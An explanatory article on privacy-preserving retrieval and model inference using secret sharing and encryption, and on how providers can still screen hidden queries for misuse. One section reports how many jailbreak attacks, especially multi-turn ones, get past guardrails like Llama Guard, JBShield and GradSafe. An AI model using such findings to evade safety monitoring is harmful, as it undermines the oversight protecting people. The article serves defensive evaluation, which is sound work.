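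Both tests leave out the dealer's preparation, which can greatly affect how many queries the servers can handle. In measurements of Spruce, servers that prepared their own random values could sustain only 185 queries an hour on the largest collection, or one every 19 seconds, although a single search took about six seconds over the same connection. Adding a dealer that used one processor core raised the rate to 966 an hour. Preparation could take considerably more work for Ming and colleagues' method, which multiplies 64-bit numbers, than for Spruce, which mostly needs random values for single bits.

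### Other ways to search hidden documents

Zyskind and colleagues published PRAG in 2023. It also hides both the query and the documents, but the way it splits numbers lets it multiply without Beaver triples and requires at least three servers.

To hide the number 23, a computer draws a random line that has height 23 at position 0. If the line rises by 5 at each step, the servers at positions 1, 2 and 3 receive 28, 33 and 38 as their shares. One share reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could have any height at position 0, but two shares determine the line. Suppose the servers also hold 3, 4 and 5 as shares of a second secret, 2. Each server multiplies its two shares, which gives 84, 132 and 190. These products lie on a parabola whose height at position 0 is 46, the product of the two secrets. Determining a parabola takes three points, so all three products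 are needed to recover 46.

The paper's comparison table lists two or more servers, but its security assumption requires that fewer than half of them be curious, so with two servers, neither could be curious. A third server allows one of the three to be curious, but it does not make collusion harder, because any two can reconstruct the query. The lawyer would have to trust that no two of the three organisations collude.

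In return, PRAG's servers communicate little while scoring. For each document, each server multiplies its shares of the question and the document at every position, adds up the products, and exchanges only one masked number with the other.

Choosing the best documents takes much longer. The servers run a tournament, comparing hidden scores in pairs until one remains. They lower the winner's score so it cannot win again, then repeat the tournament for the next document. With 131,072 documents, each tournament has 17 stages, so finding 16 documents takes 272 consecutive stages. Ming and colleagues found that PRAG took 2.84 seconds for 16 documents and 144 seconds for 1,024, while bisection took 0.751 and 0.448 seconds. Because PRAG could not use several processor cores for one query, they ran 96 copies at once and divided the time.

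Zyskind and colleagues also built a faster version that uses clusters. The servers compare the question with the centre of each cluster, select the nearest clusters with a hidden list, and search only those. This version found over 99% of the documents that an unprotected search with the same kind of index did. The index itself may miss a good match in a cluster the servers don't search.

In *CoSecRAG*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) accept the same kind of loss with two servers. They disguise the query with a mask that preserves its similarity scores, so the servers need no secure multiplications while a query is running. After scoring, the system discards unpromising clusters, which leaves fewer documents for the computationally intensive selection step. Xie and colleagues report that queries ran 19 to 58 times faster than with PRAG, and preparation 2 to 16 times faster. Compared with Ming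 and colleagues' system, queries ran up to 99 times faster and preparation up to 34 times faster, but that system examines every document, while CoSecRAG's search is approximate. That difference could matter more than speed to a lawyer who must not miss a relevant case.

Spruce still examines every document, but it shortens each embedding to a 128-bit code, trained so that similar texts get codes that differ in few places. The servers hold these bits as XOR shares, so they can find the differences between two codes without communicating, by each taking the XOR of its own shares. They need to communicate only to count the differences and compare the count with a limit.

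Hua and Xiao choose the limit in advance from sample queries, so the servers need one comparison per document instead of 13. In their tests, finding the limit by bisection during the query took about three times as long.

The short codes are too crude for the final ranking, so Spruce uses them to pick candidates, typically several hundred to 2,000. The user's computer then downloads the candidates' full embeddings, ranks them, and fetches the chosen texts with the XOR method. That method works here because both servers store identical copies of the texts, encrypted with a key that only the users' side has.

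A search took 0.21 to 2.97 seconds on the four collections, about seven times faster than Ming and colleagues' system. Ranking quality was 95 to 98% of an unprotected search's. However, the servers learn which encrypted entries are candidates, which Ming and colleagues' protocol is meant to hide.

### When the operator can read the documents

All four systems hide the publisher's documents from the server operators. This protects a valuable collection, but it also means the provider cannot inspect it for dangerous material, such as instructions for making a weapon. The provider would have to rely on the publisher to check the documents before splitting them.

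*Pisces* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead involves only a user and a single server, and is designed to keep the user's question from the server and the server's documents from the user. The server holds the documents in readable form, as a hospital might hold its own records. The selected passages go in encrypted form to a language model that can work on encrypted data, so the user receives an answer without seeing the passages. *Pisces* also combines search by meaning with search by keyword, which helps with exact terms such as drug names.

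This arrangement doesn't require two operators to promise not to collude, but the cryptography is slower. Hua and Xiao measured about 24 seconds per query on their smallest collection and 183 seconds on one with 2.7 million documents. On the two larger collections, Pisces did not finish within their 300-second limit.

PILLAR is much faster because it hides only the question. It uses one server and assumes that the documents are public. The user's computer privately looks up lists of documents that contain the question's keywords, fetches those documents' embeddings and ranks them itself. Its fastest configuration took 0.098 seconds on MS MARCO, a standard test collection. However, its type of PIR first sends the whole collection to the user's computer, which processes it and stores some of the resulting data. That is acceptable for an encyclopedia but not for a legal publisher that sells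 access to its commentary.

One-server search becomes slower when the user also wants protection from a server that cheats. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (Tremblay Thibault, 2026) presents a protocol that hides the query and lets the user check that the server searched correctly. A query over a collection the size of a clinical reference work took one to three minutes of server time. The two-server systems answer in seconds because they assume both servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares.

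## What the service can still learn

Splitting a query hides its content, but not the fact that the lawyer sent it. Her firm has an account, so the provider knows who is searching. Both operators see the network address behind each query, when it arrives and how many came before it.

They can also estimate how many documents she wants. In Ming and colleagues' system, if there are 131,072 documents and the operators see thirteen rounds, they can infer that she will accept 16 to 31 documents. Her computer then sends a separate PIR request for each text, so the operators can count the texts unless her computer adds dummy requests.

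Details like these can reveal sensitive information. If a law firm's searches in an insolvency collection jump from ten a day to three hundred, an operator may guess that one of the firm's clients is close to bankruptcy.

### Timing and message sizes

A search would reveal more if it stopped as soon as it succeeded. Every search starts with a threshold of 0 and then tries 0.5 or −0.5. If the lawyer's computer stopped after the second round instead of running all thirteen, the operators could conclude that only about 16 documents scored above 0.5, and that the question was therefore an unusual one for that collection. With a fixed number of rounds, the search takes equally long whatever the question is, with one exception. If a search runs out of rounds and the computer immediately continues it in a second query, the operators can notice the repeat.

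Ming and colleagues do not try to hide patterns across queries. They acknowledge that timing can reveal information and suggest putting a metadata-private messaging system in front of the service. Such systems make it hard to tell who sent which message, for example by mixing many people's traffic and adding dummy messages.

That would interfere with the monitoring that still works, because a provider can limit an account's queries only if it knows which queries come from that account. A safeguard that Ming and colleagues propose for the publisher has the same requirement. Each search tells the user slightly more about the collection than the documents do, because her computer learns how many documents reach each threshold. In the example, this is at most 13 counts of about 17 bits each, or 221 bits. The servers could keep a running total for each user and refuse further queries once it reached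 a limit.

The length of a key can reveal something about the mask. If a mask pushes a range past the end of the circle, the range splits in two, and a key covering both pieces would be longer. Ma and colleagues therefore pad all keys for the same function to the same length. For one function they tested, this raised the computing time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

### Can an operator rank the documents?

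Ming and colleagues claim that an operator who follows the protocol learns nothing about the query or the documents. Their published algorithm does not seem to achieve this, because it uses a single mask for all the scores in a round.

Suppose there are four documents, the servers calculate modulo 97, and the mask is 70:

| Document | Hidden score | Number both operators see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 82 |
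| 2 | 31 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 75 |

An operator can arrange the opened numbers around the circle as 75, 82, 0 and 4. The long stretch from 4 to 75 is empty, so 75 must be the lowest score and 4 the highest. Document 2 is the best match, followed by documents 3, 1 and 4. The operator also learns the exact gaps between the scores in that order: 4, 15 and 7. With the real modulus, the order is much easier to see because all possible scores fit into about one two-billionth of the circle.

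The last step of the search has a similar problem. The servers check that every entry in the lawyer's final list is 0 or 1, and the published algorithm again uses one key for all of them. If the entries share a mask, the opened numbers take only two values. With 14 matches among 131,072 documents, the 14 numbers that differ from the rest mark the documents she is about to fetch.

An operator learns little from a ranking of numbered documents unless it knows what they contain. It could subscribe and fetch documents like any other customer to learn the text at each position, then read the lawyer's best matches and infer her subject.

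The operator could probably also work out the query's embedding. The difference between two scores gives one linear equation in the embedding's 1,024 unknown numbers, so an operator that knew the embeddings of 1,025 suitable documents would have enough equations to solve for the query's embedding. It could compute the document embeddings from the texts, since the embedding model is public. Hua and Xiao point to attacks that turn embeddings back into text, so the operator might recover something close to the original question.

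All of this follows from the published algorithm, but Ming and colleagues' program may create its masks differently. Their traffic figures suggest that it does not, because they count only one set of keys per round, which allows only one mask. Hua and Xiao ran the program to measure its speed, which does not establish how it creates masks. Confirming that would require reading the code or hearing from Ming and colleagues.

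If this reading is right, the proof covers a different protocol from the one in the algorithm. The simulator's random numbers would be spread over the whole circle, while the real masked scores would be close together, so anyone could tell the two apart.

The flaw looks fixable. The lawyer's computer could send the servers shares of the threshold instead of keys. The servers would subtract the threshold from every score and test whether the result is below zero, using keys from the trusted dealer with a fresh mask for each score. At about two kilobytes per comparison, thirteen rounds with 131,072 documents would require roughly 3.6 gigabytes of keys for each server, and every query would need new keys. Ming and colleagues' measurements do not include this overhead.

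### A leak that the designers measured

The operators in Spruce see which encrypted entries are candidates, so they also know how many there are and when two queries produce the same set. The data owner shuffles the entries before uploading them, so an entry's position does not reveal its subject, but entries that keep appearing together are probably about similar things.

Hua and Xiao tested how much an operator could learn from this. For up to 1,500 entries in each collection, they used the candidate sets to guess the ten other entries most similar to each one. With ordinary test queries, 2% to 7% of the guesses were correct. When they ran 20,000 queries spread across each collection, the figure rose to 10% to 28%. It fell by 39 to 57% when the user's computer added two random entries for every real candidate.

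The operator in these tests knows none of the documents or queries. An operator that recognised a few documents could label the groups around them by subject, and Hua and Xiao did not measure how much it could learn this way. Still, a set of candidates reveals much less than the exact gaps between all the scores.

### When the prompt reaches the model

After the search, the lawyer still needs a model to answer her question from the 14 documents. Her prompt stays private if she runs the model on her own computer, but if she uses a hosted model, the host can run its usual checks on the prompt.

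If the model's host also provides the retrieval service, hiding the search protects the user very little, because the same company sees the question a few seconds later when it reaches the model. Private retrieval is more useful when the user trusts the host more than the retrieval provider, or reads the documents herself. The publisher also has reason to care who hosts the model, since the host sees the retrieved texts in plain text.

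Two servers could also run the model itself on shares. Liang and colleagues say their private retrieval system can work with private model inference, so the question stays hidden throughout.

### How two servers run a model on shares

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. Most of the computation is multiplying the lists by *weights*, numbers the model learned in training. If the weights are public, each server can multiply its own shares by them without contacting the other.

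Other steps are harder. To work out how much each token matters to the others, the model multiplies hidden numbers together, which requires Beaver triples. It also uses nonlinear functions such as *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one.

Ma and colleagues break these curves into pieces, each with a simple formula. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged has the formula 0 × *x* on the negative side and 1 × *x* on the positive side. The servers open a masked version of *x* and apply their keys, which give them shares of the correct multiplier, 0 or 1. Neither operator can tell which it is. The servers then use a Beaver triple to multiply the hidden *x* by this multiplier. A smoother curve needs more pieces and formulas with higher powers of *x*, but the procedure is the same.

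FuseFSS, their system, builds on Sigma, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024 and which had a separately designed protocol for each such function. Ma and colleagues tested both on the same machine, with one graphics processor for each server:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Time, Sigma | Time, FuseFSS | Data each server sends, Sigma / FuseFSS | Keys, Sigma / FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
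| BERT-base | 110 million | 128 | 1.61 s | 1.15 s | 1.06 / 0.89 GB | 18.1 / 13.7 GB |
| GPT-2 | about 120 million | 128 | 1.42 s | 1.07 s | 0.89 / 0.78 GB | 15.3 / 11.9 GB |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 128 | 4.03 s | 3.00 s | 2.83 / 2.38 GB | 48.8 / 37.1 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 64 | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | not reported | 146 / 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 64 | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | not reported | 175 / 160 GB |

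The privacy protection barely affects accuracy. On standard tests with the BERT and GPT models, FuseFSS's arithmetic changed the scores by less than 0.6 percentage points.

These times are optimistic because both servers ran on the same machine. Ma and colleagues estimate that BERT-base would take 3.4 seconds with two servers on a fast local network, and 9.9 seconds over a slower connection with a four-millisecond delay. Their formula implies about 1,100 rounds of communication. The same calculation gives about a minute over the connection between Singapore and Hong Kong that Ming and colleagues measured, even for a short paragraph and a model from 2018.

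Systems without a dealer seem to be even slower. Ma and colleagues also tried BOLT and BumbleBee, which each took about five minutes to run BERT on 128 tokens. Both systems ran on ordinary processors, though, so the comparison isn't fair.

### How far this is from frontier models

Prompt length may be a bigger obstacle than model size. The LLaMA tests stopped at 64 tokens, while the lawyer's 14 documents might easily come to 8,000. With LLaMA-7B, going from 32 to 64 tokens added 44 gigabytes of keys, or about 1.4 gigabytes per token. At that rate, her prompt would use up more than ten terabytes of keys.

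The traffic grows faster than the length of the text, because the model compares every token with the others. When Ma and colleagues gave BERT-base four times as much text, 512 tokens instead of 128, each server sent seven times as much data. All these figures are for a single pass through the model. A chatbot makes one pass for every token it writes, although later passes can reuse some of the earlier work.

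Frontier models raise another problem because their weights are trade secrets. Ma and colleagues generally assume public weights. Their method can also work with weights that the servers hold as shares, but then even the simple multiplications involve two hidden numbers. The developer would also have to place one share of its most valuable asset on another organisation's server and trust that organisation not to cooperate with anyone inside the developer who wanted to steal the model.

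If the weights are public, the lawyer can more simply run the model herself. A good laptop can run a model with seven or eight billion parameters, which hides her question from everyone and needs neither a dealer nor a second server. Running a model of that size on shares makes sense mainly for people whose devices are too weak for it. The technique would be most useful for models too large for any user's own hardware, but for those the published results do not come close to a practical service.

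In *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise see the amount of computation and communication required as the main barrier, and they hope to reduce it by redesigning models to suit the cryptography. One system they describe, XONN, restricts weights and intermediate values to −1 and 1, so the multiplications require very little computation or communication. But its designers mainly tested it on image-recognition networks, and it is unclear how much of a large language model's ability would survive this restriction.

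Ma and colleagues acknowledge that faster private inference could make abuse harder to prevent. They suggest controlling access, limiting the number of requests, and checking outputs where someone is meant to see them. The first two work without reading prompts or answers. Who can check outputs depends on who combines the answer's shares. A law firm can check the answers if its own gateway combines the shares for its staff, but if only the lawyer's computer does, no one else can check them.

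### What the provider sees in each case

In the table below, "hidden" retrieval means a two-server search that works as intended, without the mask problem. A "hidden" model runs on the user's own computer or on shares. If one company provides the retrieval and hosts the model, it sees everything listed in both columns.

| Retrieval | Model | What the retrieval provider sees | What the model's host sees |
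|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | The query, the scores, the documents, the account and the times | The question, the documents, the answer, the account and the times |
| Hidden | Open | The account, network address, times, number of queries and approximate number of documents | The question, the documents, the answer, the account and the times |
| Open | Hidden | The query, the scores, the documents, the account and the times, but not the answer | Nothing if the user runs the model; otherwise the account, the times and the length of the texts |
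| Hidden | Hidden | The account, network address, times, number of queries and approximate number of documents | Nothing if the user runs the model; otherwise the account, the times and the length of the texts |

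## Screening hidden queries for harmful requests

The two servers can test the lawyer's question for misuse without being able to read it. In the 1980s, Andrew Yao, followed by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, proved that several parties can compute any fixed function of their secret inputs without showing each other the inputs. Two servers can do this if they can add and multiply shares. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, multiplying two answers gives 1 only when both are yes, and subtracting an answer from 1 reverses it. These two operations are enough to build any program that does a fixed amount of work. A misuse test is such a program, so the servers can run it on shares and get shares of a *flag*, the yes-or-no result.

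The proof does not guarantee that this will be fast. A program that works on readable text can stop at the first forbidden word, but the servers cannot detect a match, so they have to go through the whole list every time. Running a test on shares also doesn't make it more accurate, so a classifier that misses half of all harmful questions will still miss half. Somebody also has to choose the test beforehand. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* explains that the participants first agree on a function and then compute it.

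### Counting hazardous documents

Suppose a publisher's collection of 131,072 technical reports includes 400 about weaknesses in the control systems of power stations. The publisher keeps these reports because the engineers who protect those systems need them, but it labels them as hazardous before splitting the collection and tells both servers which positions have the label.

Ming and colleagues do not propose such a test, but it needs only the hidden list of ones and zeros that their search already produces. To count the hazardous documents among the selected ones, each server adds up its own shares at the labelled positions. With five documents and shares modulo 97, it could look like this:

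| Document | Hazardous? | Selected? (hidden) | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | 33 | 64 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 71 | 27 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 8 | 89 |
| 4 | no | 1 | 52 | 46 |
| 5 | yes | 1 | 90 | 8 |

Working modulo 97, Server A adds 71, 8 and 90 and gets 72, and Server B adds 27, 89 and 8 and gets 27. These sums are shares of 2, the number of hazardous documents the query selected.

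The servers count the hazardous results without exchanging messages. To decide whether to flag a query, they compare the count with a limit, which adds one comparison to the roughly 1.8 million in the search. A fixed limit would more readily flag people who fetch 150 documents at a time, but the limit can also be a proportion of the results. To flag queries for which more than a tenth of the results are hazardous, the servers multiply the hazardous count by 10, subtract the total count and test whether the result is above zero. If a query selects 14 documents and two are hazardous, the result is 20 − 14 = 6, so the query is flagged. With one hazardous document, the result is −4 and the query is not flagged.

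The publisher makes the difficult judgement before the split, while it can still read its documents. It can use the best available classifier or human experts, and needs to judge each document only once. Both operators can see from the labels where the sensitive material is, but the publisher can hide this by splitting the labels into shares as well. The servers then need 131,072 multiplications, which they can do in a single round.

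The test only detects hazards that are in the collection. Someone who searches building regulations to plan a burglary will select no labeled documents. The test also cannot distinguish an engineer from an attacker who wants the same reports.

### Testing the question's embedding

The servers can also test the question itself with a *linear classifier*, which needs only the shares of the question's embedding that they already hold. The classifier is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and a cutoff. The servers score the embedding against the weights as they would against a document, and the classifier flags the question if the score is above the cutoff.

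For example, take the weights (−2, 1, 4) and a cutoff of 0. The lawyer's question, (0.6, 0.8, 0), scores −1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = −0.4, so it is not flagged. A question with the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 + 3.2 = 3.8 and is flagged. The provider finds the weights by training on questions that people have already labeled harmful or harmless.

If both servers know the weights, each multiplies its own shares by them without contacting the other, and they work together only on one comparison. A provider may prefer to split the weights into shares too, keeping them secret so that nobody can test questions on a copy of the classifier. A list of 1,024 hidden weights has the same format as the embedding of a hidden document, so the servers can treat the classifier as document number 131,073 and score it along with the rest.

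No published retrieval system seems to include this test, but the technique is not new. Reich, Todoki and colleagues used it to detect hate speech in tweets in *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Personal Text Messages with Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2019). One party held the tweet and the other held the classifier. They split both into shares, using random values from a trusted dealer, and neither party saw the other's input.

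Their fastest version took just under a second per tweet, and the linear classifier accounted for only 0.04 seconds of that. The parties spent the rest finding which of 50 telltale words the tweet contained, by comparing each of its words with each word on the hidden list. Cutting the list from all 123,482 words and word pairs in the data to the 50 most informative reduced the time per tweet from an hour and a half to 2.6 seconds, without any loss of accuracy. In a retrieval service, the user's computer has already turned the text into an embedding, so the servers can skip the word matching, but they then depend on the user to send the right embedding.

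The accuracy was modest. The fastest version classified 72.4% of the tweets correctly, compared with 60% for a program that always answered "hateful". The most accurate version reached 74.4% but took 26 seconds. Embeddings capture more of a text's meaning than a list of 50 words, and *Reflex-Guard* (2026) compares seven small classifiers that use embeddings of readable prompts to detect harmful ones. But an embedding mainly represents what a text is about, and people with good and bad intentions often ask about the same things.

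A small neural network could pick up subtler patterns than a single list of weights. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes one with 12.6 million parameters that takes as input 4,096 numbers from inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B as it processes a prompt. On BeaverTails, a standard test, the network's F1 score was 82.7. F1 is out of 100 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful texts and raises few false alarms. WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters, scored 84.4.

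With public weights, such a network would need only about 5,200 nonlinear steps on shares, so it would add little overhead to a search. However, its inputs exist only while the large model is running, and running that model on shares accounts for most of the overhead. A network of the same size could take the question's embedding as input instead, but it would have less information, and the published scores do not measure how well it would do.

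### Running a language model on the hidden text

The servers could screen requests more carefully by running a complete language model trained to recognise harmful ones. The lawyer's computer would then have to split the text of her question as well as its embedding.

The screening model doesn't have to be large. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents classifiers with 145 to 209 million parameters. On prompts from the Aegis 2.0 test, the two smaller ones scored an F1 of 80.2, compared with 77.2 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. They did much worse on multilingual prompts, scoring 66 to 70, while the best large model scored 86. They were also weak at judging a model's answers, but a retrieval service only has to screen questions.

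Minko and colleagues ran their classifiers on readable text, but measurements by Ma and colleagues suggest how much time and communication a similar model would need on shares. BERT-base, which is slightly smaller, took 0.55 seconds to process 32 tokens, about the length of a one-sentence question, and each server sent 179 megabytes. That is faster than the search itself with 131,072 documents, but the many rounds of communication would add roughly half a minute over the connection between Singapore and Hong Kong. The smaller classifiers have 22 layers, compared with 12 in BERT-base, so they would probably need nearly twice as many rounds.

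A model the size of Llama Guard 3 would need much more computing time and key data. Ma and colleagues' system took 7.7 seconds to process 32 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B and used up 109 gigabytes of keys. Llama Guard also takes a set of instructions with every prompt, which makes its input longer.

Ordinary services reduce this computation with a cascade. Minko and colleagues, for instance, pass only the uncertain cases to a larger model. This doesn't work as well on shares, because the servers cannot see which cases are uncertain. They must either run the large model on every query or open the small model's result, which reveals something about the query to the operators.

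### Guardrails for an encrypted model

The closest thing to a full test of hidden screening is in *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which uses only one server. The system relies on *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it cannot read. The user encrypts a prompt, the server runs a language model on it, and the user decrypts the answer with a key that only the user has.

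Min and colleagues point out that earlier work on such systems mostly focused on servers that might try to learn what users send, and ignored users with bad intentions. Their design assumes the user follows the protocol but may send any prompt, including a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse.

The server runs a guardrail, a test for harmful prompts, alongside the model. The result is an encrypted number *g*, which is 1 if the prompt seems safe and 0 if it seems harmful. The server cannot read *g*, so it cannot decide whether to send the answer. It combines the answer *Y* with a prepared refusal *R* instead:

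*Z* = *g·Y* + (1 − *g*)·*R* + *ε*

The user receives the answer if *g* is 1 and a refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request" if *g* is 0, and the server never learns which one was sent.

The last term, *ε*, is random noise, which the server adds because *g* is never exactly 0 or 1. This type of homomorphic encryption can only add and multiply, so the server has to approximate the comparison between the guardrail's score and its threshold. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the model's answer is the first, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal is the last, (0, 0, 0, 1). If *g* is 0.01, then without noise the user would receive (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). The largest number correctly indicates the refusal, but the 0.01 reveals the blocked answer. With noise, the user might receive (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94), which still indicates the refusal but hides the 0.01. The noise is proportional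 to 1 − *g*, so it almost disappears when the prompt is safe.

Two servers working on shares would not need the noise, because their comparison keys give shares of exactly 0 or 1. No trace of a blocked answer would remain.

Min and colleagues tested three guardrails with Llama 3 8B as the main model. Llama Guard is a separate model that reads the prompt. JBShield examines the numbers inside the main model after it has read the prompt, and GradSafe examines how the main model's weights would have to change to make it more willing to comply. The tests used 2,215 attack prompts or conversations in six groups and 1,805 harmless prompts. Another language model judged whether the answers to the attacks were harmful.

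| Guardrail | Attacks that got a harmful answer | Attacks the guardrail let through | Harmless prompts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 7.1% | 38.7% | 1.83% |
| JBShield | 11.0% | 77.0% | 0.06% |
| GradSafe | 10.8% | 62.3% | 0.17% |

Far more attacks got past the guardrails than succeeded, because the main model itself refused most of them. JBShield and GradSafe mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. The averages give each of the six groups equal weight, although some had 100 attacks and others 1,000. If every attack counts equally, Llama Guard reduced the success rate from about 13% to about 10%.

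Encryption caused almost none of this weakness. The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as the ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases, so the same guardrails would have done about equally badly on readable prompts. This is encouraging for the cryptography, but it suggests that a good test for harmful requests is not yet available.

The guardrails did worst against attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages. All three let through at least 98.5% of these 600 conversations, and Llama Guard reduced the attacks' success rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%.

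The guardrails added no delay, mainly because generating 200 tokens under encryption took longer than running each guardrail. But they needed extra hardware. Running Llama Guard separately used about 140 gigabytes of memory on a second graphics processor, and running it together with the main model halved the number of prompts the system could handle at once. A retrieval service has no such long step during which screening could run, so users would notice the wait.

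### Which monitoring tasks survive

The servers can *block a single request* by working on shares. They run any of the tests above, then use the same idea as Min and colleagues' formula, multiplying every entry in the lawyer's final list by 1 minus the flag. A flag of 0 leaves the list unchanged, while a flag of 1 makes every entry 0, so she can fetch nothing. This takes 131,072 multiplications in one round, and neither operator needs to learn whether the query went through.

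*Matching against known harmful items* also works, and biologists have built a system for it called SecureDNA. Companies that make DNA to order can use it to check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism, while keeping both the orders and the list of hazards secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes how several key servers each hold a share of a secret key. Together they turn each piece of an order into a fingerprint without seeing the piece. A database holds fingerprints of the hazards made with the same key and counts the matches. The system is designed so that both sides learn only the number of matches.

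Exact matching suits DNA better than questions, since anyone can rephrase a question. A retrieval service could instead keep the embeddings of known harmful questions and look for close matches, as it does with documents. With 1,000 such questions, the servers would score 1,000 more embeddings and make 1,000 more comparisons, which is negligible next to the search. As with documents, each comparison would need its own mask.

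*Limiting rates* requires no cryptography as long as the provider knows which account sent each query.

*Linking related requests* is harder, but the servers can do a simple version with shared counters. After each query, the servers hold shares of a flag, and each adds its share to a running total for the account. The two totals are shares of the account's flag count, which neither operator can see. Once a day, the servers compare the count with a limit, such as five, and reveal only whether the account has exceeded it. To remove old flags from the count, they can keep a separate counter for each day and discard the oldest.

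Counters can also detect combinations of subjects, such as a software weakness, remote access and security tools in Houze's example. The servers could run three linear classifiers on every query, one per subject, each with its own counter. Three comparisons would check whether the counters are above zero, and two multiplications would combine the results into a single flag. The operators would not learn which subjects an innocent user had asked about.

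The servers could also add up the classifiers' scores instead of the flags, so that twenty slightly suspicious questions would count as much as a few very suspicious ones. If the weights are public, this takes almost no extra work, because each server can keep a running total of its own shares.

Counters like these find only patterns that somebody has written down, and a system administrator could easily trigger the example rule. A language model that read the whole history would have a better chance of understanding it, but long texts are especially demanding to process as shares. The servers would also have to store weeks of shares, so anyone who later obtained both sets could read weeks of questions. It is unknown how well any form of linking would work on hidden queries. Min and colleagues leave guardrails for encrypted conversation histories to future work, and their results suggest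 that current guardrails would work poorly even on readable histories.

*Human investigation* is impossible while a query remains split into shares. An investigator can read the query only if someone reconstructs it or the user reveals it. Min and colleagues note that operators of ordinary services can fall back on reading a conversation, and that encryption removes this option.

Even services that only want to block requests automatically normally rely on reviewers to catch mistakes. If a law firm makes 300 searches a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1.83% of them, as Llama Guard did with harmless prompts, the firm gets five or six false flags a day. Because the queries are hidden, nobody at the provider can review and clear them. The provider also cannot use its classifier's mistakes to train a better one, so it has to rely on complaints and examples from elsewhere.

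*Discovering new kinds of abuse* is also mostly impossible. The servers could in principle still group queries by subject, because that is a fixed computation they could run on shares, revealing only the size and average embedding of each large group. An analyst might then notice that interest in some subject had suddenly doubled, but she could not read a few of the queries to find out why, and reading queries is usually how an analyst recognises something new.

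The idea for a new test therefore has to come from outside, for example from a police report or from a service that can read its traffic. If the servers have kept the shares of old queries, they can run the new test on those too, and so search for things that nobody had thought of when the queries arrived.

### Controls that don't depend on the query

A provider can also reduce misuse without testing queries. The most reliable way is to control what enters the collection, since a hidden query cannot retrieve a document that isn't there. This works well for a legal publisher with a well-defined subject, but less well for a service that indexes millions of web pages, where useful and dangerous information are hard to separate.

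The publisher with the 400 reports on power stations could put them in a separate collection and check each customer's employer and purpose before granting access. The operators would then see who searched the sensitive collection, but not what they searched for. Ming and colleagues' servers could also enforce a stricter cap on results there, so that one search could not extract a large part of the collection. For dangerous material with few legitimate users, this arrangement may be a better safeguard than any classifier.

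Restricting access requires identifying the caller, which is easy to get wrong. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found a structural weakness in SecureDNA's login protocol, which let customers verify the servers but did not let the hazard database or the key servers identify whom they were communicating with. A server that cannot identify its customers cannot enforce a separate limit for each one. In a two-server retrieval service, both servers should check the account, because neither can detect from the shares that a query comes from the wrong person.

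Of the safeguards that Ma and colleagues suggest for private language models, checking the output is the hardest to apply to retrieval. Only the user's computer can reconstruct the documents, so the provider can't check them. A customer can still route its staff's searches through its own gateway, which can check both the questions and the documents and keep a log for investigations. This protects against misuse by a rogue employee but not by the customer itself.

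## Who learns the result, and which queries are opened

After a misuse test, each server holds one share of the flag, and neither operator knows the result. The servers can use the shares without revealing them, send them to the user or the provider, or use them to determine whether to open the query itself. This choice affects how the provider can enforce its rules and what an innocent user loses when the test wrongly flags a query.

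### From a silent block to an open query

The most private option is to act on the flag without showing it to anyone. The encrypted guardrail of Min and colleagues comes close because it hides from the server whether a prompt was blocked, but the user sees a refusal. In a search, erasing the final list would also reveal the block to the user, whose computer already has the number of documents that reached the threshold.

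The servers could hide the block by testing the question before the search. In every round, they would then multiply the results for the 400 hazardous reports by 1 minus the flag, so a flagged search would run as if those reports were not in the collection. This would limit misuse, but the provider could not suspend anyone. If the test wrongly flagged an engineer's question, she would never know that the search had left out the report she needed.

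If only the user learns the flag, she can appeal or rephrase her question. To appeal, she shows the provider her question. If the servers have kept their shares, they open the embedding so the provider can check that it matches the question. A feature that Apple (2021) designed for children's accounts is similar. The device warns a child who is about to view or send a sexually explicit image, and can notify the parents of a child under 13, but Apple learns nothing.

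Attackers can rephrase their questions too. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for finding known illegal images. It hides matches from users because anyone who could see them could submit test items and work out what was on the secret list.

The provider can instead receive the flag, or a category such as "malware", and then suspend the account or ask a corporate customer to investigate. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also relies on a limited signal. How much a one-bit flag reveals depends on the test. For example, a positive result from a test for insolvency questions could expose a law firm's client. Twenty yes-or-no results together can single out one of a million possibilities, so the servers should limit how many results they open per query.

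With shared counters, the provider learns only that an account has passed a limit.

The servers can also open only the flagged queries. They multiply each of the embedding's 1,024 numbers by the flag and send the provider both shares of the results. The provider receives the embedding if the flag is 1 and only zeros otherwise. Human reviewers need text, so the user's computer would have to split the text into shares as well.

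| Who learns what | Blocking | Suspension | Investigation and appeal | Legal report | What an innocent user can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns the flag | Yes | No | No | No | Search results, without knowing it |
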